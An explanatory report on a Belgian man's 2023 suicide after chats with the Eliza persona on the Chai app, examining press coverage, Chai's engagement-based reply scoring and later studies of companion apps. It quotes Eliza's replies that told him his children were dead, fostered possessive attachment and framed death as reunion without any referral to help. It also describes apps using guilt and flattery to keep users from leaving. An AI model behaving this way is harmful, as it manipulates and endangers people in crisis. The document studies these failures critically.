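# The 2023 suicide of a Belgian man after conversations with the Eliza chatbot on the Chai app

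## What happened to Pierre, and how much does the published record show?

In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot character on the phone app Chai. He was a researcher in the health sector, married, with two young children. Almost everything known about him comes from one article in the French-language daily La Libre, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (28 March 2023), which contains an interview with his widow and a few lines from the chats. The newspaper called him Pierre and his widow Claire, and she has stayed anonymous. Readers in distress can call 1813 (Dutch), 0800 32 123 (French) or 02 648 40 14 (English) in Belgium, and the online directory Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.

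A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies to whatever a user types. A companion chatbot uses such a model as a friend, partner or character rather than a tool for tasks. The character, or persona, consists of a name, a description, some facts to remember and sample dialogue, which the model receives along with the user's messages. The linguist Emily Bender told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that language models don't understand the situation they are in, but that people are likely to find meaning in their text because it sounds plausible.

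Chai Research, the American company that runs the app, supplied a default character named Eliza. Motherboard's reporters also found several user-made characters with the same name but different personalities. La Libre does not identify which one Pierre used. The name recalls ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, which mostly repeated users' own words back to them. The chatbot on Chai shares no technology with that program.

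### Claire's account

The interview came about through Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian engineer who teaches the ethical and legal side of AI at Vlerick Business School. Claire's father heard her call for more accountability from technology companies on Terzake, a current affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, and wrote to her about his son-in-law. She met the family and put them in touch with La Libre. She was also present when Claire and her parents talked to the reporter, according to Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, an interview with De Ketelaere that the newspaper ran the same day. The conversation with the family lasted about two hours. Claire said she wanted to protect her children from publicity and to keep other people from going through what her husband had.

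By Claire's account, everything was fine until about two years before Pierre's death. His employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate, but his enthusiasm faded, and the results of his last publication disappointed him. He put the thesis aside and began to read about climate change as thoroughly as he did everything else. His favourite authors were Jean-Marc Jancovici, a French engineer who writes on energy and climate, and Pablo Servigne, who writes on the collapse of industrial societies. He always kept *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the consequences of endless economic expansion, at hand. Claire says he developed eco-anxiety, or distress about climate change, and that it became an obsession.

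Pierre became absorbed in his reading and withdrew from his family. He told Claire that he no longer saw any human solution to global warming, and he placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. During this time he also became very religious.

About a year before he died, and well before he found Eliza, Pierre went through a bad period, and Claire pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment. Claire recalls that the psychiatrist called him "an original", meaning an eccentric. La Libre also mentions a psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time, but gives no dates.

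Pierre began talking with Eliza six weeks before his death. He told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she had no reason to worry, and at first she paid little attention. Then she saw him typing more and more frantically on his phone or laptop, until he seemed to have time for nothing else. She compares Eliza to a drug that he took refuge in morning and evening. She learned what the conversations were about only after his death, when she found them saved on his devices.

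Claire watched her husband's decline over two years and his absorption in the app over six weeks, but her understanding of what Eliza contributed comes from reading the chats after his death, when she was grieving and knew how they had ended. That makes the text of the chats important, though it is no reason to disbelieve her.

### The chats

La Libre's reporter had access to the conversations and printed only a small part of them. In the newspaper's general description, Eliza went along with Pierre's reasoning almost systematically, "never contradicted him", and even seemed to push him further into his worries. De Ketelaere, who had also read exchanges, told Lovens that the early ones were fairly standard for a chatbot. They dealt with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and how new technology might help solve the world's crises.

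Later, when Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied, "They are dead", although they were alive. When he asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her". Eliza also promised that it would stay with him "forever" and that they would live together "as one person, in paradise".

De Ketelaere reports that Eliza's replies contained exclamations such as "Oh, God no…" and what she considers false claims to remember earlier discussions. She also cites a piece of quasi-spiritual advice that made her fear for any child or teenager who might meet a similar chatbot. She concluded from the human-sounding language that somebody was having fun with Pierre through the chatbot, but her evidence for this is thin. She says she learned from online discussions among people who build Chai personas that the rules did not let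 them type replies in real time, though they could load samples of human dialogue beforehand. A model trained on human conversation will produce exclamations without anyone typing them, and no published message shows a person intervening.

Pierre Dewitte, a legal researcher at KU Leuven who later brought a complaint against Chai, told the newspaper Le Soir that the chat history included concrete exchanges about the nature and means of suicide. Motherboard repeated his remark in English. Of the exchanges La Libre printed, only the final conversation partly matches his description.

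That final conversation is the only continuous stretch of chat in print, at thirteen short lines, seven of them Eliza's. Eliza first asks why Pierre had not acted sooner if he had wanted to die, and he answers that he probably wasn't ready. Eliza asks whether he had been thinking of it during an earlier act of self-harm, and he says that of course he had. Asked whether he had been suicidal before, he says he had been once, after a Bible verse that he took to be a sign from Eliza. Eliza asks whether he still wants to join it, and he says he does. When it asks whether he has any request, he asks for a hug, and it replies, "Certainly." La Libre reports that the discussion broke off there.

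Pierre's answers in these lines tie both an act of self-harm and an earlier suicidal episode to Eliza, which would put them within the last six weeks. But the only earlier crisis in Claire's published account is the visit to the emergency department about a year before, and La Libre does not explain how the two fit together. His answers may not be reliable, because a language model can generate questions about events that never took place, and Pierre had by then come to see messages and signs in what Eliza wrote. He did confirm the act when asked, though. If his answers were literally true, the danger was plain in the conversation before the last day, and a warning might have reached him earlier.

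La Libre does not give the date of the death, which Claire preferred to keep vague, or the time between Eliza's last message and the death. A gap of minutes would suggest a closer connection than a gap of days.

### Errors in the retellings

The story spread quickly, along with two mistakes. One concerns whether Pierre or Eliza first suggested that he sacrifice himself. La Libre quotes a description of the chats in which the relationship turns mystical at some point and Pierre offers his life in return for Eliza's promise to look after the planet and save humankind with AI. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*, an English summary of the article, attributes the description to Claire. Several outlets reported this order correctly. De Standaard, a Flemish daily, wrote that Pierre suggested the sacrifice and that the chatbot "seemed to encourage him in this". Euronews' *AI chatbot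 blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) gives the same sequence but omits "seemed".

Other reports attributed the idea of Pierre's sacrifice to Eliza. *Belgian man’s conversations with chatbot lead to suicide*, on the Philippine news site Inquirer, says the chatbot suggested that Pierre sacrifice himself. Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot*, on the technology site Futurism, went further and said that Eliza "repeatedly urged him to kill himself". Nothing that La Libre printed supports "repeatedly urged". The only published account of the exchange about sacrifice is a one-sentence paraphrase of Pierre's side. Eliza's answer to his offer, which is the most important evidence on this question, has never been published.

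The other mistake was to name ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had come out four months earlier and was then in the news almost daily. The mistake began with La Libre's article, whose introduction mentions a chatbot using "ChatGPT technology". In the newspaper's interview with De Ketelaere, published the same day, the model is correctly identified as GPT-J, an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI that Chai had adapted. An early version of the story in The Brussels Times, an English-language Belgian paper, was headlined *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023). On 29 March the paper added a note withdrawing its statement that OpenAI had developed the technology.

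Even so, the error has persisted. The OECD incident database entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* names GPT-J in its summary but calls the system a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" a few lines later. The page labels both passages as AI-generated. Even careful publications have made smaller errors, and in December 2024 The Washington Post described Pierre as Dutch.

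### Did Eliza cause his death?

Asked whether her husband would have ended his life without the six weeks of conversation, Claire told La Libre that he would still be here. The newspaper adds that the psychiatrist Pierre saw occasionally shares this feeling and was very shocked by the news. It does not quote the psychiatrist, give reasons for the view, or mention whether the psychiatrist had read the chats. Belga News Agency's summary calls this person "the psychiatrist who treated her husband", which suggests a closer acquaintance than La Libre describes.

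VRT and the news magazine Knack knew of the case before La Libre published its article, but held the story back. Tim Verheyden, who covers technology and social media for VRT, wrote in the week after the article that both had known for weeks. VRT had been preparing to interview Claire and first sent questions to the AI expert acting as the family's intermediary. Some were about the company. Others were about whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have had a psychosis, or was taking medication that can affect behaviour. According to Verheyden, the intermediary dismissed these as intrusive and sensational and replied that the point was to prevent another such death, not to examine this man's case. VRT did not take part in the interview because it would not get answers to certain questions and, Verheyden added, was no longer welcome. He thought that a story "just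 a little too simple" was being pushed very hard.

La Libre wrote that no question in its interview went unanswered. Its article covers part of what VRT wanted to know, reporting the emergency visit and that Pierre occasionally saw a psychiatrist, and De Standaard wrote that he had a history of psychological difficulties. La Libre's article doesn't mention psychosis or medication. A family has every right to keep such things private, but a doctor would ask about them first when judging how much a chatbot had contributed, and an outsider can't judge that with much confidence without them.

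Much of the coverage conflated three claims that need different evidence: that Eliza failed to stop Pierre, that it encouraged him, and that he would have lived if he had never talked to it.

The claim that Eliza failed to stop Pierre is well supported. In the final conversation, Pierre confirms that he has harmed himself and still wants to join Eliza, and no reply tells him to seek help. De Ketelaere told Lovens that the chat should have broken off or warned him as soon as suicide came up, but that it carried on as if nothing had happened. Even Verheyden, the most sceptical of the Belgian journalists, granted that the printed lines show, if anything, that the chatbot did not stop him. He questioned whether anyone should expect that of software, but he also called the lack of a referral to suicide prevention services a missing safeguard that critics had pointed out for some time. Chai added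 such a message after the death. Eliza may have suggested a doctor or a helpline somewhere in the six weeks of text, but La Libre and De Ketelaere both read exchanges and neither reports this.

Whether Eliza encouraged Pierre to kill himself depends partly on what "encouraged" means. No published line tells him outright to end his life. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) states that the chatbot encouraged him to do so, citing Claire's statements and the chat logs, but it quotes only the lines about love, rivalry and paradise that La Libre had already printed. Those lines fit a looser sense of the word fairly well, in which a reply makes death more attractive or treats it as settled. The opening question of the last conversation reads as a reproach for waiting. The promise of a shared life in paradise, followed by a question about whether he still wanted to join Eliza, presents dying as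 a reunion. Pierre, who was worried about his children's future, had also read in the chat that they were already dead. De Standaard's reporters, posing as a depressed user, created a Chai persona and got it to encourage suicide, which shows that the app could do so but not what Eliza wrote to Pierre. Encouragement in the looser sense looks hard to deny from the published lines, but showing that Eliza told him outright to kill himself would require the unpublished chats.

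The claim that Pierre would have lived without the chatbot is the hardest of the three to support, and it is the one in La Libre's headline. The timing supports it: Pierre had been in distress for two years, but he wrote in the chat that his suicidal episodes came after he met Eliza, and he connected each of them with it. Two people who knew him, one of them a psychiatrist, believe the claim. However, he had been through a crisis a year earlier that was serious enough for a hospital visit, and his isolation, growing religious preoccupation and loss of hope also came before the app. His worsening condition could also have led him to use the chatbot more. Both could be true, each reinforcing the other, and six weeks of near-constant agreement would be a plausible way for that to happen.

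Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a prominent critic of language models, had predicted in 2022 that a death linked to a chatbot would come within a year. But he wrote that causality could not be fully established in Pierre's case, because Pierre was clearly already vulnerable and such events usually have several causes, near and distant. His criticism of the chatbot was narrower. He argued that a competent professional reading the last conversation would have recognised an imminent risk and urged immediate care. That criticism holds whether or not a better response would have saved Pierre.

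Dated logs of all six weeks of conversation would reduce the uncertainty most. They would show whether Pierre's thoughts of suicide grew after particular replies or were already there when he started chatting, and how Eliza replied when he offered to sacrifice himself. His medical history would also help. As of December 2026, neither appears to have been published, and no inquest, prosecution or lawsuit by the family is publicly known. The Washington Post reported an official investigation that began in July 2024, but its subject is Chai Research.

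## Why did Eliza answer as it did?

In March 2023, the month La Libre reported Pierre's death, Chai Research published a technical paper on how it made its chatbots hold users' attention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a language model that generates several possible replies and a second model that scores them. The user receives the highest-scoring reply. Chai's co-founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan, co-wrote the paper. It doesn't mention Pierre, but it is the best public evidence of what Chai wanted its chatbots to do.

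### A model trained on fiction

Chai started from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-J learned to continue text from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that includes profanity and lewd or abusive language. Its documentation, Wang and Komatsuzaki's *GPT-J 6B* (2021), warns that the model is not a product in itself and that nobody should deploy it without further training, supervision or moderation. It also recommends that a person filter the output, since offensive text can appear without warning. That was hardly practical for Chai Research, which reports over 70 million replies a day in an undated blog post about the same system.

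Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen text to change how it writes. Irvine and colleagues found that standard conversational data led to "bland and uninteresting responses". They instead used a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature, which gave more captivating ones. Their paper links to lit-6B, a public model from a developer who goes by hakurei. According to PromptLayer's *lit-6B*, a description on a site for AI developers, the model's two gigabytes of training text consisted of light novels (short Japanese-style popular fiction), erotica and annotated literature.

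This choice probably explains much of Eliza's tone. Declarations of love, jealousy of a wife and promises of eternal union are far more common in romantic fiction than in customer service transcripts. A model trained on such fiction tends to respond to talk of a dying planet and a sacrifice with a line that would suit a scene in a novel. That training doesn't teach it to break off the story when the other speaker is a real person in danger.

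### How Chai scored and chose replies

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences often pay people to rank thousands of replies. Chai's researchers considered this slow and expensive, and doubted that hired raters could judge what was engaging. They instead counted a reply as a success if the user kept talking after it.

Take a session of N exchanges, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Reply number i counts as engaging if at least K user messages follow it:

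y = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and y = 0 otherwise.

In a session of ten exchanges with K set to 2, the first eight replies got the label 1 and the last two got 0. Chai tried K values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 2 worked best. A second label came from the button that lets users ask for a different reply. Replies that the user regenerated got 0, and all others got 1.

These labels trained the reward model, for which Chai adapted GPT-2, an older and mostly much smaller language model from OpenAI. It reads the recent conversation together with a candidate reply and gives a score R, its estimate of the probability that the reply deserves the label 1. For every user message, the fiction-trained GPT-J then writes four candidates, r₁ to r₄, with some randomness so that they differ. The user gets the one with the highest score:

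chosen reply = the r among r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ for which R(r) is largest.

Generating sixteen candidate replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but it required more computing and took longer. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so Chai kept using four.

The labelling rule ignores why a user stopped writing, a weakness that matters for someone in Pierre's position. The last reply gets a 0 whether the user gave up in boredom or put the phone away to call a doctor.

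For example, suppose a user writes that everything feels hopeless and that he has nobody to talk to. The replies and scores below are invented.

| Candidate reply (invented) | Score R (invented) |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry. That sounds hard." | 0.52 |
| "Please ring your doctor today, and tell someone close to you how you feel." | 0.61 |
| "What was the worst part of today?" | 0.74 |
| "I'm here and I'll stay with you. Tell me everything." | 0.83 |

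In this example, the system sends the last reply rather than the advice to ring a doctor, because earlier users often left the app after reading similar advice. Chai has not published scores for replies to distressed users, so its real reward model may have behaved differently. People might well stay and talk after a reply that takes their distress seriously. But the rule gives a reply no credit for being good advice, and if none of the four candidates mentions a doctor, the reward model cannot choose one that does.

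### What Chai tested

The researchers randomly assigned Chai users to a chatbot with a reward model or to the same chatbot without one, and followed each group for at least twelve hours. Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of user messages in a session. A reward model trained on 12 million rows of data, each containing a reply and the conversation before it, raised this average by about 51%. A model trained on the same amount of data to predict regenerated replies raised it by about 21%.

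A longer test measured retention, the share of new users still active thirty days after their first conversation. Chai Research calls this its "north star metric". The test compared three reward models, each with a different target, with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
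| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would have stayed without a reward model, a 30% gain would raise that to 13. The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, which suggests that users came back partly because the replies were better, and not only because the chatbot kept them talking. Some of the improvement may therefore have been harmless, such as fewer incoherent or off-topic replies.

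The exact figures may be unreliable because the published text still has placeholders such as "X%" where results should be, and its abstract gives a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, higher than any result in its tables. But the direction of the effect is hard to doubt because it appeared in several separate tests with large groups.

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention, none of which measures users' wellbeing. Star ratings come closest to measuring users' opinions, but they apply to single messages, and 84% of them were the maximum four stars. A user who grew more isolated and returned every day would have improved the results.

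The main measure also left out the most absorbed users. Of the 531,044 conversations the app hosted on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, which was reasonable because a few enormous ones can make an average meaningless. But this cutoff removed thousands of very long conversations, where heavy dependence would be easiest to find. If Claire's description of her husband's use is right, some of his may have been among them.

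It is unknown whether the reward model chose Eliza's replies to Pierre. A paper from March 2023 reports a thirty-day test that must have begun by early February, so some users were already receiving replies chosen this way around the time of his conversations. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives the date when Chai released the system to all users, and a user in a comparison group would have had a chatbot without it. Chai also tested at least one other fine-tuned version of GPT-J.

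The founders accepted responsibility for the chatbot's general direction. Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model for the death, because Chai itself had worked to make the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging". The link to lit-6B complicates this slightly, since another developer seems to have done that model's fiction training, but Chai chose the model and built the scoring on top of it. In the same interview, Beauchamp spoke of a "model that they can love" and said that users had asked to marry it, so the company knew that users were becoming emotionally attached and, at least in part, wanted them to.

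### Persona settings and the suspicion of manipulation

The same language model can play a rock star or a possessive girlfriend, depending on the persona. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023) lists the settings a Chai user could fill in for a new persona. The first message opened every conversation and could set a mood or start a role-play. The "memory" held lasting facts, including how the persona spoke and how it felt about the user. The "prompt" described a scene or gave sample dialogue for the model to imitate. An optional "temperature" setting controlled how random the replies were. Because the settings apparently accompanied every message, a few sentences by the persona's author could influence the whole conversation.

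Users could publish their characters, and Chai ranked the most popular by engagement and average conversation length. Authors who wanted to rank higher therefore had an incentive to write characters that kept users talking, which the reward model also rewarded. Nobody has published which of the app's Elizas Pierre used, or its settings, so it's impossible to know how much of its possessiveness came from what its author wrote.

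De Ketelaere went further, suspecting that somebody was toying with Pierre through the chatbot. Besides the exclamations, she pointed Lovens to remarks such as "Work sucks" and to how a bot could say it was tired or had had a busy day. She had joined online discussions among makers of Chai characters. One called himself "Pervert Bully", and others had phone numbers from England, India and the United States. She described this world as the dark web, although Chai was available in Apple's and Google's app stores.

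Chai's training on fiction can explain these remarks. Characters in novels complain about work and say they are tired, and a model trained on novels will write such lines when they fit. Sample dialogue in a persona's prompt makes them even more likely. Eliza could also claim to remember earlier discussions without having a lasting memory. GPT-J can process at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly 1,500 English words, and the persona's settings use up part of that. Eliza could refer correctly to anything still within that limit. Unless the app supplied older text again, the model had no access to it, but it could still write a convincing "I remember". In their own complaint, written a few weeks after the interview, De Ketelaere and Dewitte state that Chai's chatbots do retain information from previous conversations.

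She said herself that live typing was against the rules, but a weaker version of her suspicion is plausible. A stranger may have written a jealous or controlling Eliza for amusement, published it, and never known that Pierre was talking to it. The persona's settings would confirm or rule this out, and Chai is most likely to have kept them.

### The ELIZA effect

People readily attribute understanding and feeling to a program that produces the right words, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, the program picked out a keyword in the user's message and turned it into a question or short phrase, as a psychotherapist might. When it found no keyword, it replied with prompts such as "please go on". People still told it intimate things. Weizenbaum later wrote that even very short exposure to a simple program could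 induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he spent much of his later life warning against using machines in roles that call for compassion.

Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, offered the programme a milder explanation, that people who talk to chatbots are often engaged in a kind of play and aren't necessarily deceived. Pierre's case doesn't fully fit either account. He knew that Eliza was a chatbot but came to read signs in its messages, so knowing this evidently doesn't prevent attachment. Unlike Weizenbaum's chatbot, Chai's could also declare love in fluent prose, and Chai could select the replies that kept people writing.

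### Later studies of companion apps

Irvine and colleagues assumed that users talk longer when they find a chatbot captivating. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School study, gives reason to doubt that this is always true. It examined what happens when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, including Chai. After four exchanges, the simulated user said it was leaving, and two of the researchers classified the reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss.

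Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.ai. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5% (27 of 200 replies). The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness service, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion chatbot can evidently let people end a conversation. Chai's figure describes the app two years after Pierre's death, so it doesn't show how often Eliza tried to keep him from leaving a conversation.

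The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user, people stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra time, but enjoyment did not. Many participants answered out of politeness while repeating that they wanted to leave. People can therefore chat longer because they feel pressured as well as because they enjoy it, and a measure like Chai's counts both as success.

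These were single sessions with paid volunteers, so they are a poor guide to six weeks of attachment. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the manipulative replies result from optimisation or developers' instructions, or are a side effect of fine-tuning. De Freitas (2026) adds in a webinar summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, that people who sensed an intention to manipulate them were less easily drawn back by curiosity.

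A chatbot's replies are only part of how an app keeps its users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found manipulative interface design and game-like features in five popular companion apps.

La Libre's description of the chats also resembles what researchers call sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users or goes along with them against the truth or their own interests. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that optimising for engagement can worsen sycophancy, and that commercial incentives may make it permanent in companion apps. The paper cites OpenAI's account of why the company withdrew an overly agreeable version of its GPT-4o model. Chai's scoring could also encourage sycophancy if users tend to leave when a chatbot contradicts them, but Irvine and colleagues did not test for this.

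The most direct evidence on distressed users concerns other apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbot configurations in 960 twenty-turn conversations with simulated people in a suicidal crisis. Three were characters on Character.AI, one was Replika, and four were general-purpose models. Another language model marked harmful behaviour, such as validating dangerous beliefs or taking the place of professional care. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful marks per conversation, against 5.0 for the general-purpose models. They responded without judgement fairly often but rarely referred anyone to crisis help. Coverage of crisis referral was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose models.

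The users were simulated and an AI model did the marking, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the size of the gap. The problem also occurs outside companion apps. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose model from Elon Musk's AI company, did about as badly, with five or more harmful marks in 82.5% of its conversations, compared with 10% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Liao and colleagues could not determine whether training, instructions or product design was responsible.

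Five or more harmful marks appeared in 85% of conversations with Character.AI's best friend persona, 87% with the bully and 93% with the therapist. The friendly persona was hardly safer than the hostile one. If Chai's app behaved similarly in 2023, Pierre's choice among the Eliza characters may have mattered less than the system they all shared.

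## What did Chai change, and did it work?

At the end of March 2023, as Pierre's death became public, Chai Research added a crisis message to its app that pointed users who mentioned suicide to an organisation that could help. Reporters who tried the app afterwards still got harmful replies. Three years later, Australia's online safety regulator found that Chai had not been directing users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages.

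### The crisis message

Before the change, De Standaard's reporters tested the app by posing as a depressed user. The chatbot sent a few encouraging replies, then harmful ones. Neither this conversation nor the reporters' earlier ones about suicide triggered an alarm or a referral, according to *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). The app already filtered sexually explicit content, though users could switch the filter off. Chai therefore had some way of detecting a sensitive subject, but the reporters saw no sign that it was detecting talk of suicide.

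Around Friday 24 March, the reporters sent Rialan a screenshot of a harmful reply. He answered that the bots were meant to be friends, that Chai had never intended to harm anyone, and that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent back a screenshot meant to prove that since Monday 27 March, the day before La Libre published its article, the app had been showing a warning whenever suicide came up.

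Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature from the second it heard about the death. The founders told Business Insider that the feature was reaching all users that day, which was after the Monday Rialan had named. Both dates could be right if the message went to some users first and the rest later. Chai often tested changes on part of its user base, but neither founder is on record as giving this explanation.

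It is also unclear what prompted the work. Beauchamp did not tell Vice when the company learned of the death, and De Standaard does not mention telling Rialan about it. The screenshot may have played a part. But if Beauchamp's account is right, a company with a handful of employees built the safeguard quickly once it decided to, and could probably have done so before Pierre opened the app.

When a conversation touched on something that "could be not safe", in Beauchamp's words, the app placed a helpful text underneath it, as he said Twitter and Instagram do. An image he sent to Vice shows a user asking a persona called Emiko what it thinks of suicide. The persona gives a mildly disapproving answer, and the details of a suicide hotline appear with it.

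Adding a notice beneath a chat does not change what the language model writes. A user could still see a hotline number on the same screen as a harmful answer from a character they had grown attached to. The comparison with Twitter and Instagram is a little generous to Chai, because notices on those platforms usually accompany users' posts, while Chai's own model wrote the replies.

Vice tested the app after the change and still got very harmful replies when its reporters explicitly asked for help with suicide. It does not mention whether the crisis message appeared during its test. Business Insider also got harmful replies when it tried the app after the change.

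These tests were small and don't show how often the app responded badly. Vice made explicit requests, while De Standaard had a conversation about low mood, so their results can't be compared as a before and after. The tests do show that the model could still give the same kind of reply after Chai added the new message. It is unclear whether the message helped anyone. Some users may have called the number, but the company has not published figures on how often the message appeared or what people did next.

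Pierre's last conversation mentioned suicide openly, so it would probably have triggered the message. That would have met part of De Ketelaere's demand that the chat either warn him or break off, but Eliza's replies would have continued above the message.

### Did safer chatbots keep more users?

Chai Research published two papers on safety in the months after the death. Neither mentions Pierre or the crisis message. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk et al., April 2023) examined whether moderation made the chatbots less enjoyable, measuring enjoyment by retention after thirty days. A thirty-day test published in April must have begun by the end of March, so it was probably not planned as a response to the news.

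The researchers assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of the chatbot, all based on the GPT-J model fine-tuned on novels. Some versions were trained further on edits, which are replies that users had rewritten to their own taste. For one version, the researchers used an OpenAI moderation tool to remove unsafe edits from the training data. Another was trained on all the edits, and a third combined that training with a moderation layer that rejected responses it classed as unsafe.

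To measure safety, a separate program called toxic-bert estimated the probability that each of 10,000 replies was unsafe. The score is one minus the average:

safety = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If three replies had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average would be 0.4 and the safety score 60%.

| Version of the chatbot | Safety score | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | baseline |
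| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on filtered user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all user edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all user edits, with a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of safety is good for business. The table supports this only partly. Training on users' edits raised retention whether or not the edits were safe, and the unfiltered edits raised it more. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the moderation layer, and retention was about 5% higher with it. The paper gives no group sizes or margins of error, so that gain could be noise, but these figures show no sign that blocking unsafe replies drove users away.

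That weakens any argument that Chai couldn't afford stronger filters. But the filters in this study were not designed for someone in Pierre's position. The listed categories of unsafe text are hate, sexual content and violence, with subcategories for threats, minors and graphic material, but not self-harm. A filter for toxic language would also probably allow a tender promise of life together in paradise. And a chatbot that interrupted an intimate conversation to suggest a doctor might lose more users than one that only avoided insults, which the study did not test.

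### Screening personas and counting words

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, June 2023) describes the company's measures to keep harmful personas off the app. When a user creates a persona, the system feeds it thousands of logged conversations from the platform and samples its replies. An automatic classifier checks the replies, and Chai discards the persona if the classifier finds it insufficiently safe. A similar check blocks unsafe images. The company also logs every conversation, reviews some periodically and can trace any reply that a user flags.

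This screening could catch an Eliza that somebody had written to be cruel, because such a persona would probably be cruel in many of the test conversations. It is less suited to catching a persona that behaves normally with most people but goes along with one man's delusions over six weeks. De Ketelaere found Pierre's early chats fairly ordinary. The paper does not report how many personas failed the check, how unsafe a persona had to be to fail, or when the screening began.

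The researchers also wanted a single number for the safety of the whole platform. They compiled a list of words that are "not safe for work", covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and counted how often these words appeared in each day's conversations:

score = listed words in the day's conversations / all words in the day's conversations

A lower score is supposed to mean a safer app. The score fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. Lu and colleagues concluded from these drops, and from reading randomly chosen conversations, that their model was safe to deploy.

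Pierre's chats show what is wrong with the measure. Chai did not publish its list, but "suicide" would presumably be on it. The table below applies the formula to one reply from his last conversation, one from an earlier chat, and an invented reply like one a helpline volunteer might give.

| Reply | Words | Listed words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly." (Eliza, last conversation) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
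| "I feel that you love me more than her" (Eliza, earlier) | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| "I'm worried about you. Are you thinking about suicide? Please call a suicide helpline now." (invented) | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |

By this measure, Eliza's replies are perfectly safe and the helpline volunteer's is not. Almost all of the rest of the last conversation would also count as safe. Eliza's question about whether Pierre had been suicidal before would probably be flagged, but not the one about whether he still wanted to join Eliza. A chatbot could improve its score by avoiding the word "suicide" with a suicidal user, which is close to the opposite of what a crisis service would want.

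The platform's size also hides individual cases. Chai hosted about two million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or roughly a billion words, so one disastrous conversation would make no visible difference to the daily score. Lu and colleagues call the score a proxy and acknowledge that safety is hard to capture in a single metric. The score may be a reasonable guide to how much sexual or abusive language the app carries, but it can't show that the app was safe for people in distress.

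### Later checks from outside

In 2024 Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, created a companion on Chai and told it he was tired of living. He wrote in the magazine L'Espresso that September that the companion had encouraged the idea, and he asked whether Italy should block access to such services. This was one conversation, and Scorza was not a neutral tester. But the result closely resembles what De Standaard's reporters had found eighteen months earlier, also using a persona they had created. Either his companion passed the screening Chai had described in 2023, or the screening did not cover it.

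On 2 April 2025, US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Beauchamp about the risks of companion apps to young people (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025). They noted that at least two people had died by suicide since 2023 after extensive conversations with chatbots. One was a 14-year-old boy. They did not identify the other, but the date is consistent with Pierre's death.

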